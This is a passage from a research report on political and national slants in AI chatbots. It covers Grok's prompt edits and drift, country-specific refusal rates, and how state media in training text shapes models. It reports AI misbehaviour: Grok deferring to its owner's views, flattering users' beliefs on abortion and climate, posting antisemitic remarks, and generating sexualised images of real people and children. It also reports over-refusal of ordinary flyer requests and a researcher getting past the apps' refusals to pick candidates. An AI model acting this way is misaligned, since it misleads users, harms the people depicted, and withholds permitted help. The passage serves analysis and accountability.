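Other results fit badly with the idea that chatbots refuse more often where criticism is legally risky. Turkey enforces laws against insulting its president, but Llama and Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer against President Erdogan. A flyer against Taiwan's president wouldn't put a Taiwanese user at risk of prosecution, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other four freer places. The model may treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because China claims it. The models' own explanations are unreliable evidence of why they answered as they did.

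A model could also protect the user without refusing, by warning them about the law and then writing the flyer, which would leave the decision to the person who would bear the risk. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Brisbane" to the prompt could test the two interpretations. If the refusals disappeared, concern for the user would be the better explanation. Ozerov ran a related test by telling models that a company in a particular country was using them. Some gave answers less favourable to China when that country was the United States than when it was China.

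Foreign models can also pick up Chinese norms more directly, because developers build on Chinese open-weight models, but the norms do not always transfer. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that generated the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model distilled from it that generated the opposite claim. Ozerov, however, found that OpenAI's newest image model sometimes used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

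### What depends on the questions, the app and the date

Pan and Xu chose their subjects because censors or human rights groups had singled them out. BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate therefore applies to a list of mostly forbidden subjects, and someone using the chatbot for homework would see far fewer refusals. Pan and Xu wrote the list in June 2023, so it contains nothing about later events. It also wasn't designed to find subjects that American developers restrict, and a list that was might make the American models look worse.

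The wording of a question can also affect the results. Pan and Xu describe the artist Ai Weiwei as a "pro-democracy activist" in their question about him, and they suspect that "artist" might have produced fewer refusals. Ozerov found that requiring a yes or no answer changed some results substantially, and that models then more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. The Board's main finding is based on only two requests.

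Most of these studies sent questions to the model through a programming interface, which can bypass the filters on the developer's own website. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the websites of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. The researchers' program typed 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, started a new chat for each one, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's server.

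The researchers found filters at three points: when the user submits a question, when the service searches the web, and while the model is answering. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen consistently blocked the same questions when users submitted them. They blocked answers much less consistently, and sometimes the website hid an answer only after nearly all of it had reached the user's computer. A test of the model alone would count such a response as an answer, even though the user sees a refusal.

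Pan and Xu also noticed penalties that would not show up in a count of individual answers. Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and deleted it from the user's history, and users who repeatedly asked blocked questions could have their accounts suspended.

The models also change quickly. Ablove and colleagues tested Kimi 1.0, CEIAS tested Kimi K2.5 a year later, and by October 2026 Ozerov was testing Kimi K3. The Board ran its test in March, published the results in July, and warns that they may not hold for later versions of the same models.

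## How Grok's answers changed over time

Elon Musk, Grok's owner, wanted it to differ from other chatbots, and its answers can be compared before and after it was changed. He announced several of the changes in public, and xAI began publishing the instructions behind them in May 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Musk wants Grok, which xAI launched in November 2023, to be "maximally truth-seeking" and less left-leaning than its rivals. These two aims can conflict, because the evidence sometimes favours an answer that Musk would call left-wing.

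Early versions of Grok did not stand out much from other chatbots. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* recounts that an early audit found Grok leaned left, and that xAI promised in 2023 to make it more neutral. Tangermann reported for the technology site Futurism that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Grok who would be the better president, it chose Kamala Harris.

### Instructions added and withdrawn in 2025

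In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network Musk owns. The reasoning Grok displayed included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

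On 14 May someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about organised killings of white farmers, when people asked about baseball, animals and taxes. The change affected which subject Grok raised more than what it concluded. In the baseball reply that Czopek quotes, Grok called the claim highly debated but added that South African courts had described it as imagined.

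xAI called the change an unauthorised modification that had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company promised stricter reviews and began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Musk continued to complain about Grok's answers. In June, Grok wrote that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. According to WUSF (2025), when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would correct that by morning, and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training. Their suggestions included the false claim that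 second-hand smoke doesn't exist.

Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI added instructions to the prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users soon noticed a change. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be detrimental and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

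On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline, deleted posts and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. Musk said the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. His explanation is partly plausible, because a provocative account had started the exchange and users then asked leading questions.

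xAI's later account instead blamed a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had published. He attributed such gaps to the company's habit of updating the collection by hand. People outside xAI therefore could not have predicted the episode by reading the published instructions, even two months after the company promised transparency.

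### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded one word, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. It did the same for questions about abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

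A report by the news agency AFP, published in SpaceDaily, found that Grok cited Musk for only some questions. When asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok consulted polls, then Musk's posts, and its output included a remark that a candidate's plan for a higher minimum wage might conflict with Musk's vision. Replacing "you" with "one" in Willison's question about whom to support produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

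The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. xAI explained that when someone asked the model what it "thought", it inferred that it should agree with its maker and searched for its maker's views. On 15 July the company added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also said it was working on a fix to the model itself, which suggests that it did not consider the new instruction sufficient.

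*Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt from this period. The prompt allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. It also told Grok to trust its own knowledge and values, an odd instruction from a company trying to change the model's politics, since those values are whatever its training produced.

### The New York Times analysis

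The New York Times tried to measure how these changes affected Grok's answers. Using xAI's interface for software developers, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They approximated older versions of the chatbot by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives most of the examples below, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describes the temporary move to the left.

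| Version in 2025 | Instructions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Don't defer automatically to mainstream authority or media | Grok said it could not judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Assume media viewpoints are biased, and don't avoid politically incorrect claims | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
| After the antisemitic posts | "Politically incorrect" instruction withdrawn | Answers moved clearly to the left |
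| 11 July | Act more independently and don't blindly trust the mainstream media | Answers moved right again, and Grok said that there are only two genders |

By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData. On 15 July xAI again allowed Grok to be politically incorrect.

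More than half of Grok's 41 answers (at least 21) moved to the right and a third (about 14) moved to the left, so no more than about six stayed where they were. An average would not show most of these changes. If 21 answers had moved right and 14 had moved left, all by the same amount, the average would have shifted by only 7/41, or about a sixth of that amount. The gap between Grok's economic and social answers also grew, according to heise online, so the edits made Grok less consistent as well as more conservative overall.

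Replaying old prompts isolates the effect of their wording only if the model stays the same, but xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 two days before the last version in the table. The quick reversals earlier in July are the clearest evidence that the prompt mattered, because nobody retrains a large model in two or three days.

### What the business version adds

xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without the instructions it used on X, which the Times called "Unprompted Grok". On the same questions it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Neutral is a relative term here, since other tests place ChatGPT left of centre. But the comparison indicates that the slant of the public version in July 2025 came mostly from a few sentences in the prompt, and that training had left the model close to its rivals. That closeness is not surprising, since xAI has to some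 extent distilled OpenAI's models.

A system prompt can therefore move a chatbot away from the common pattern overnight, but not precisely. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify a position on abortion or the minimum wage, so the model infers one from its training. This may be why the same edits moved economic and social answers in opposite directions. A longer prompt could state positions on specific issues, but it would cover only those its writer thought of, and critics could read them once xAI published the prompt.

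Instructions can also have unintended effects. Alex Mahadevan, who works on artificial intelligence at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that one sentence can completely change a chatbot's responses. He said that an instruction to be politically incorrect was bound to produce a large number of politically incorrect posts.

### Newer versions, newer measurements

Four months after the July changes, Grok still disappointed some conservatives. PJ Media's *Grok recommends voting Democrat when given sample ballots* (2025) describes screenshots in which Grok recommended Democratic candidates in Virginia and a Democratic ballot measure in California. A few screenshots from a partisan outlet are weak evidence.

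In March 2026, *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave Grok an average score of −7.8 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), while the seven other models it tested leaned left. Grok's scores varied widely across the 20 role-play scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.8, nearly four times that of most of the other models. The standard error is therefore about 6.9 (30.8 divided by the square root of 20), so Grok's average is not clearly different from zero.

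*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* provides a clearer before-and-after comparison, using the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. In each conversation, a simulated user revealed liberal or conservative views, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Another model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

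Grok 3 mostly gave users answers that matched their apparent beliefs, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 stopped doing this for liberals, who got answers scoring between 3.9 and 4.7, but still did it for strongly conservative users, who got 0.8. The score for moderately conservative users rose to 3.6, closer to the middle, so Grok did not move uniformly to the right. With refusals scored at the midpoint of 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a simple bias score would not have shown most of the change.

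Grok 4.3 also adjusted its answers on climate change to suit the user. On a scale where 10 stood for the scientific consensus, it scored 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing but 6.8 with strongly sceptical users, and it sided outright with the sceptics in about a quarter of its answers to them. It moved back towards the consensus when users pressed it. Four of the five rival systems stayed near 10 for everyone. A year after the "MechaHitler" posts, Grok scored 10 on Nazism even with a Nazi sympathiser.

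The study's preregistered plan did not include the February conversations, and GPT-5.5, the model that scored both sets, is made by a competitor of xAI. The comparison also cannot show whether xAI intended the change. But both sets used the same scripts and scoring model, so they are better evidence of change than two unrelated surveys would be.

The largest difference between Grok and a rival appeared just before the November 2026 elections. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, GPT named the Democrat in 97%, and the two agreed less than 10% of the time.

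Forcing a model to choose between candidates exaggerates its lean, because a model that consistently rates one party's candidates slightly higher will pick that party every time, just as a model with a strong preference would. Grok's choices varied somewhat with local politics, and it picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts (65%).

Ordinary users would not have seen these answers, because both companies' consumer apps declined to choose. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh later got around this with simple prompts and received largely the same recommendations. Grok's app therefore shared a norm with ChatGPT on this question, although the models behind them had very different preferences.

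Much of Grok's preference seems to come from its searches. Its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). A developer can influence a chatbot's political answers through the sources it looks up, without giving it an opinion. But Grok's training or an instruction could be what leads it to search for a conservative voter guide.

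The researchers did find additional instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's requests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had credited xAI with regularly publishing the full text of its prompts, unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta. xAI remains more open than those three, but its published prompts do not include all the instructions the model receives.

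Grok also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which xAI released in late 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models compare 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, judged Grokipedia less neutral. Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right and was harsher on socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured.

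*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,022 American politicians. On average, Grokipedia placed Republicans further to the right than Wikipedia did and placed Democrats in the same position. Encyclopedia articles avoid one problem with the chatbot tests, because no tester forced Grok to take a side.

Other measurements give conflicting results on whether Grok leans left or right. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. Grok also made a factual error in nearly 52% of its answers about elections, compared with about 36% for the four chatbots together. But a Washington Post test found that every chatbot it examined,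 including Grok, leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans shown answers from models released by late summer 2025 rated Grok's the most left-wing.

### Sexual images and the law of each country

Grok also differed from its rivals on sexualised images of real people, an issue that has little to do with left-right politics. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok generate an image of that person undressed. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,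 2026) reports that Grok also produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

X first held users responsible, announcing that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, still opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The British data protection regulator and the European Commission also began investigations.

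Within days of Ofcom's announcement, X adopted three restrictions:

- X introduced measures to stop users from editing pictures into explicit images, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*
- X limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers
- X blocked the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains

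The first two seem to apply everywhere, although the second restricts who can use the tool more than what it will produce. The third is meant to apply only in certain jurisdictions. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) likewise describes X's promise as covering jurisdictions where undressing images of real people is illegal.

This is the cheap separate version described in the earlier decision rule, since X could obey British law in Britain and leave the tool more permissive elsewhere. The regulators' powers encourage this approach. Ofcom says its job is to judge whether companies protect people in the UK from content that is illegal there, so it has no reason to ask what Grok produces for users in Texas. The norm on sexual images therefore came to depend partly on location, whereas xAI's reversals on antisemitism and Musk's opinions changed the chatbot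 for everyone.

Enforcement has been slow. Ofcom called X's measures a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open. In reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom confirmed that it had not issued a notice of contravention to X or xAI (*Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*). It was still publishing updates on the case in October (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). X made its main changes under threat of a penalty, well before any regulator had decided whether it broke the law.

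An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the Digital Services Act, which already requires large platforms to address systemic risks. A ban on the tool would give developers a clearer rule than a general duty to manage risk, but it also applies only in the EU.

### Has Grok left the common pattern?

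The record of 2025 suggests that xAI had trouble moving Grok's answers where Musk wanted them and keeping them there. xAI reversed several changes within days, Grok's answers on social issues moved away from what Musk wanted, and the version without added instructions resembled its rivals. "It's not that easy to control," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. He noted that Grok criticised Musk every day.

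The leftward drift on social issues probably came from training, which the prompt could not fully override, but the withdrawal after the antisemitic posts was a decision by people at xAI who faced a public scandal. That decision shows that even Musk's company found some answers too damaging to keep, but it isn't evidence that a model returns to the centre on its own.

The evidence from 2026 better fits a lasting departure. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 leaned right in tests through the developer interface, where the business version had looked ordinary a year earlier. If the interface still leaves out the instructions used on X, xAI has probably moved the slant from the prompt into training or the choice of sources. Such a change would be harder to undo quickly than an edit to the prompt. However, the hidden instructions that Convovo found may offer a simpler explanation, and the tests in the two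 years used different questions.

Grok differs from other chatbots more on some questions than on others. It condemns Nazism as firmly as they do, its app declines to endorse candidates, and Grok 4.3 refused to take a position in 85% of its answers on abortion. It differs most when a tester or a search pushes it to choose between the parties. A developer can evidently make a chatbot depart from the common pattern on partisan questions, but xAI took more than two years to do so, with repeated pressure from its owner and several public embarrassments.

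Outsiders will find it hard to check how long the change lasts. Users can no longer query Grok 3, and the comparison with Grok 4.3 was possible only because one researcher had saved the old conversations.

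## Experiments on where a national slant enters a model

A system prompt can change a chatbot's politics overnight, as it did with Grok, but a model can also favour a country because of its training, and that slant could enter in pre-training or post-training. Refusal tests like Pan and Xu's are run on finished models, so they can't separate these causes. Two studies from May 2026 tried to, and they seem to disagree. One attributes national slants to post-training, while the other shows that state media in the training text can produce them.

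### Seven models before and after post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared *base models*, which have had only pre-training, with the chat versions that the same developers made from them, across seven families of open-weight models. Four families are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Zhipu's GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The others are Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 4 and a model from the French company Mistral. If the chat version favours China and the base model doesn't, the slant probably came from post-training.

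Each model had to judge invented incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. A says the crew made a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate. The 79 scenarios covered subjects such as border clashes, spying and trade, and the researchers filled in the names of eight real countries, which make 28 pairs.

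A model might pick a country for reasons unrelated to any preference. The researchers therefore made the first-named country the aggressor in some versions and the defender in others, and swapped the order of the answers. For every incident, they also asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favors China should answer "China" to the first question and name the other country in the second. If it names China both times, it is probably responding to the word "China" or its position. The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed as expected. The effects kept the same direction under a looser rule that included 75 scenarios.

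Bladon and Bent scored the probabilities that a model assigned to the two answers:

log-odds = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

A score of zero means no preference. If a model gives China 73% and the other country 27%, the ratio is 2.7 and the score is about +1. A score of +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 for China, and a negative score means the model favours the other country. The score is averaged over the two answer orders. If a model scores +1.4 when China is answer A and +0.6 when China is answer B, its preference for China is +1.0, and the 0.4 difference between each score and the average reflects its tendency to choose answer A.

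These are the English results for the Chinese families:

| Family | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western families away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families, all except Yi, moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region.

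But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan's final score is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and GLM's is slightly below zero. All four companies were subject to the same Chinese rules, so the rules alone can't explain a range from −0.72 to +2.91.

Qwen's preference was also broad, averaging about +3.1 both on charged subjects such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes and on more routine ones such as trade. It was strongest against Japan and the United States (above +4.3) and much weaker against Indonesia (+0.8). Even among invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, although it can't have learned any facts about either. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, so this preference is a different effect from the narrow restrictions that Chinese law encourages.

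### Weak points of the comparison

With only seven families, the result could be due to chance. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each shift gives moderate support (p = 0.032).

GLM's base model is also odd because its preferences among countries varied more than twice as much as any other base model's. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already mixed instruction examples into the model's training. Without GLM, the count is five of six, and chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 22% of the time.

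The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that each could run on a single graphics card, and most are old. A newer and larger test, *PowerBench* (2026), measured how often 24 models refused requests that would shift power from one country to another. American and Chinese models showed a bias in the same direction between the United States and China. *PowerBench* thus found no sign that models favour their maker's country, but the refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so it could have missed a weak national effect.

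A base model only continues text, so a neutral score may mean that the test failed to bring out a preference. In English, Mistral's base model assigned just 0.04% of its probability to the two permitted answers, which makes its score almost meaningless. Qwen's base model assigned them 99.8%, so the Qwen comparison is much more reliable. Bladon and Bent still concede that they cannot tell in general whether post-training creates a bias or makes an existing one measurable.

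Qwen's score also fell, to +0.84, when the researchers asked for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer, and its actual choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. GLM, nearly neutral in the first test, now leaned clearly against China at −2.47. People usually ask a chatbot for an explanation rather than a single letter, so they would see less of Qwen's preference than the headline figure suggests.

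The study also doesn't show which step of post-training matters, or whether Alibaba intended the result. A preference among countries could be a side effect of training for politeness or safety. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in the open model Olmo 3 grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker in the next step, which trains on ranked answers. They could partly predict the changes in that second step from its dataset, without training a model on it. A developer might use a similar check to catch an unintended national slant.

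### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*), started by searching CulturaX, a large public collection of web text, for documents that share five-word sequences with Chinese state-coordinated media, which includes articles scripted by the government's Publicity Department. They found 3.1 million matches, 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

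Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that state-scripted news turned up 41 times as often as entries from Chinese-language Wikipedia. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The same phrases circulate through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect most of the material.

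A public dataset is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models produced the expected second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for general web text. This suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Meta's Llama 2 13B. They chose it because its original training text contained little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov's *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026). After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable than the unmodified model's in nearly 80% of comparisons (50% would indicate no effect). When asked whether China is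 an autocracy, the unmodified model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 articles described China as democratic and cited the party's concept of "people's democracy".

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* compares scripted articles with unscripted ones from state-controlled media and with general web pages from CulturaX. All three made the answers more favourable, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Some of the rise from 50% to 80% therefore comes from adding any Chinese text rather than from the scripted articles in particular, although the general pages probably included some state media too. The slant also spread to other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

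This experiment is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers controlled what text they added. But they added it in concentrated form at the end of Llama's training, whereas a commercial developer mixes such articles with vast amounts of other text. The 80% is how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer tone counts as much as a complete reversal.

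Governments also shape training data by removing text. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) say a model has *censorship bias* when learning from the text that remains after deletions and self-censorship makes it less likely to express views that censors routinely prohibit. They found evidence of this bias in every popular model they tested.

This influence can arise without a plan to shape chatbots. Waight and colleagues call it "indirect and unintentional" so far, as quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*. That may be changing, as *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026) reports that China has launched an ambitious plan to produce and export high-quality training data. One such curated collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, has already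 reached version 4.0 (Cowhig, 2026, *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*). *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) attributes the effort partly to United States technology restrictions, which make data a "more winnable" field for China.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

Outsiders can't retrain GPT or Claude on different text, so Waight and colleagues put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. If Chinese state media affects a model, the effect should be strongest in Chinese. Nine blinded human raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions about other subjects the result was no different from chance, so the models were not simply more positive in Chinese.

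The researchers also used language models as judges. These rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged the GPT answers and Claude Opus judged the Claude answers, which could bias the scores, but human raters also tended to rate the Chinese-language answers as more favourable.

A later repeat of the experiment used nine newer models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a panel of six judges. *Model Audit* reports that every model again gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was judged more favourable in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* compared the models within each language and ranked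 DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both.

Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that each country is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language, so its government can influence much of the text in that language. The models described the government more favourably in the national language than in English in countries where the World Press Freedom Index rates the press as less free, but there was little difference in countries with a free press. The same pattern appears with newer models in *Cross-National Audit*, which uses about 135 prompts per country.

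The 37-country result is a correlation and could have other causes. Critics in exile may write mostly in English, for example, or developers may put less work into post-training for smaller languages. The Llama experiment makes the influence of state media plausible, but it covers only China.

### How both findings can be true

The studies measured different things. Bladon and Bent's main figures come from English questions about who behaved better in an invented dispute. Waight and colleagues measured how favourably a model describes China's leaders and institutions, and found the largest effects in Chinese. A model could learn from Chinese newspapers to praise the National People's Congress without becoming more likely to take China's side over an airspace violation.

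Bladon and Bent's figures are also consistent with the data having an effect. All seven base models scored higher for China when the prompt was in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language made no difference, seven shifts in the same direction would occur about 1.6% of the time. The shifts are small, and Claude translated all the scenarios, so a quirk of the translation could have affected every model. But post-training can't explain the shifts, except perhaps in GLM's unusual base model. The claim in the paper's title that the humans, not the data, are responsible is too strong.

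Post-training can reinforce such a slant or work against it. Switching to Chinese affected the chat versions inconsistently. Mistral's score for China rose by 2.64, while Qwen's fell from +2.91 to +1.92. The average shift was statistically indistinguishable from that in the base models. Mistral also disfavoured France in English (−1.46) but favoured it in French (+0.45). The size of that change is uncertain, because in English the model assigned only 9% of its probability to the permitted answers. Still, a test in one language can miss a slant that users of another language would see.

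Work on left-right politics gives training data a larger role than Barmettler did. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.3 to 12 times in every training dataset they examined. Across eight policy areas, the average correlation between positions in the data and the models' positions was 0.87. Base models already leaned the same way as the finished ones but answered less consistently. That could explain why earlier studies placed base models near the political centre, since inconsistent answers average out. However, eight policy areas are few for estimating a correlation. The post-training data also mostly leaned the same way as the pre-training data, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two stages.

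The stages are hard to separate in commercial models too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its rules for moderating answers. A cleaner experiment would apply Alibaba's post-training to Meta's base model and Meta's post-training to Alibaba's base model, but outsiders can't run it because developers don't disclose enough about their methods.

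### How easily a slant can be removed

A difference that a developer adds late in training is easy to add and fairly easy to remove. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, is the best-known case, because two American companies retrained it to answer questions that the original avoided. One of them, the search company Perplexity, tested its version, *R1 1776*, on more than 1,000 examples and reported that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

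Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* is a second retrained version of R1. Microsoft tested it and Perplexity's version on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about subjects that R1 blocked. Its summary says that 99.3% of the samples were "blocked" for each model, apparently a slip for "unblocked". Microsoft also found that Perplexity's version had become significantly worse at a mathematics test in Chinese, possibly because of the retraining.

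Both companies evaluated their own products, and a model can answer a question but still slant the answer. Microsoft scored the replies for relevance and warns that its version may retain biases from the original. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is neither a superficial layer over a neutral model nor permanent.

Restrictions can also differ a lot between related models from one company. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored about 13% of them. Choosing only prompts that R1 had censored exaggerates the gap, but the result is consistent with the idea that much of R1's restriction came from later training.

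Instructions reduce a national slant less than retraining does. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to be as neutral as possible, its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, still odds of about 4 to 1 for China. Left-right leanings may be hard to change even with retraining, since Ceron and colleagues report that earlier post-training attempts had only limited success.

Users of a closed model depend on its developer to remove a slant. If the slant was added late in development, the developer has to add it again to each new model and can stop whenever the law or the owner's wishes change, so it lasts as long as the pressure on the developer does.

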